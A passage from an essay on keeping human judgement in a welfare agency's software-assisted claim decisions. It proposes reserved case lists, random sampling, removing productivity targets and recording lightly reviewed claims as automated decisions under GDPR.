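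The agency could instead reserve certain decisions for full human judgement. If she spends half an hour on each of six reserved claims, she still has about five and a half minutes for each of the other 54. On the reserved claims she would read the file and write down her decision and reasons before seeing any score or summary.

Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using the most effective kinds of forcing only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A model would predict which cases those are, partly from the AI's own uncertainty. This could miss the fruit picker, since the software may not rate her case as uncertain. A list that people draw up in advance is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the software detecting its own mistakes. It might include every suspension of an existing payment, every claim with irregular income, and every choice that has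 no single right answer. If the software flags 200 claims a month for suspension, spending half an hour on each would take 100 hours, which the agency can budget for.

The argument for slowing everyone down is that nobody can list every kind of case the software gets wrong. If the agency had drawn up its list before any seasonal workers applied, it might not have thought of irregular income. It can reduce this risk by also picking a few of the remaining claims at random, say one in fifty, for officers to decide without the software. Where an officer's answer differs from the software's, somebody should find out why. These claims would give officers regular practice and could reveal an unexpected weakness. Unlike a reliance drill, they don't require the agency to deceive its staff.

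Reserving some decisions for officers works only if they have time to make them carefully. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it, and they would remove productivity targets that discourage careful review. An officer whose manager still counts claims per hour will hurry through the reserved claims too.

For most agencies, a short list with a random sample seems a better use of officers' time than a small delay on every claim. When the software is new and nobody knows its weak points yet, having officers judge every claim first is safer until the agency has enough results to draw up a list.

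If officers only glance at the claims the agency doesn't reserve for them, the software is in effect deciding those claims. The agency should record them as automated decisions, without an officer's number beside the word "accept". Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an agency in the EU may also need a law that authorises such decisions and a way for claimants to challenge them.
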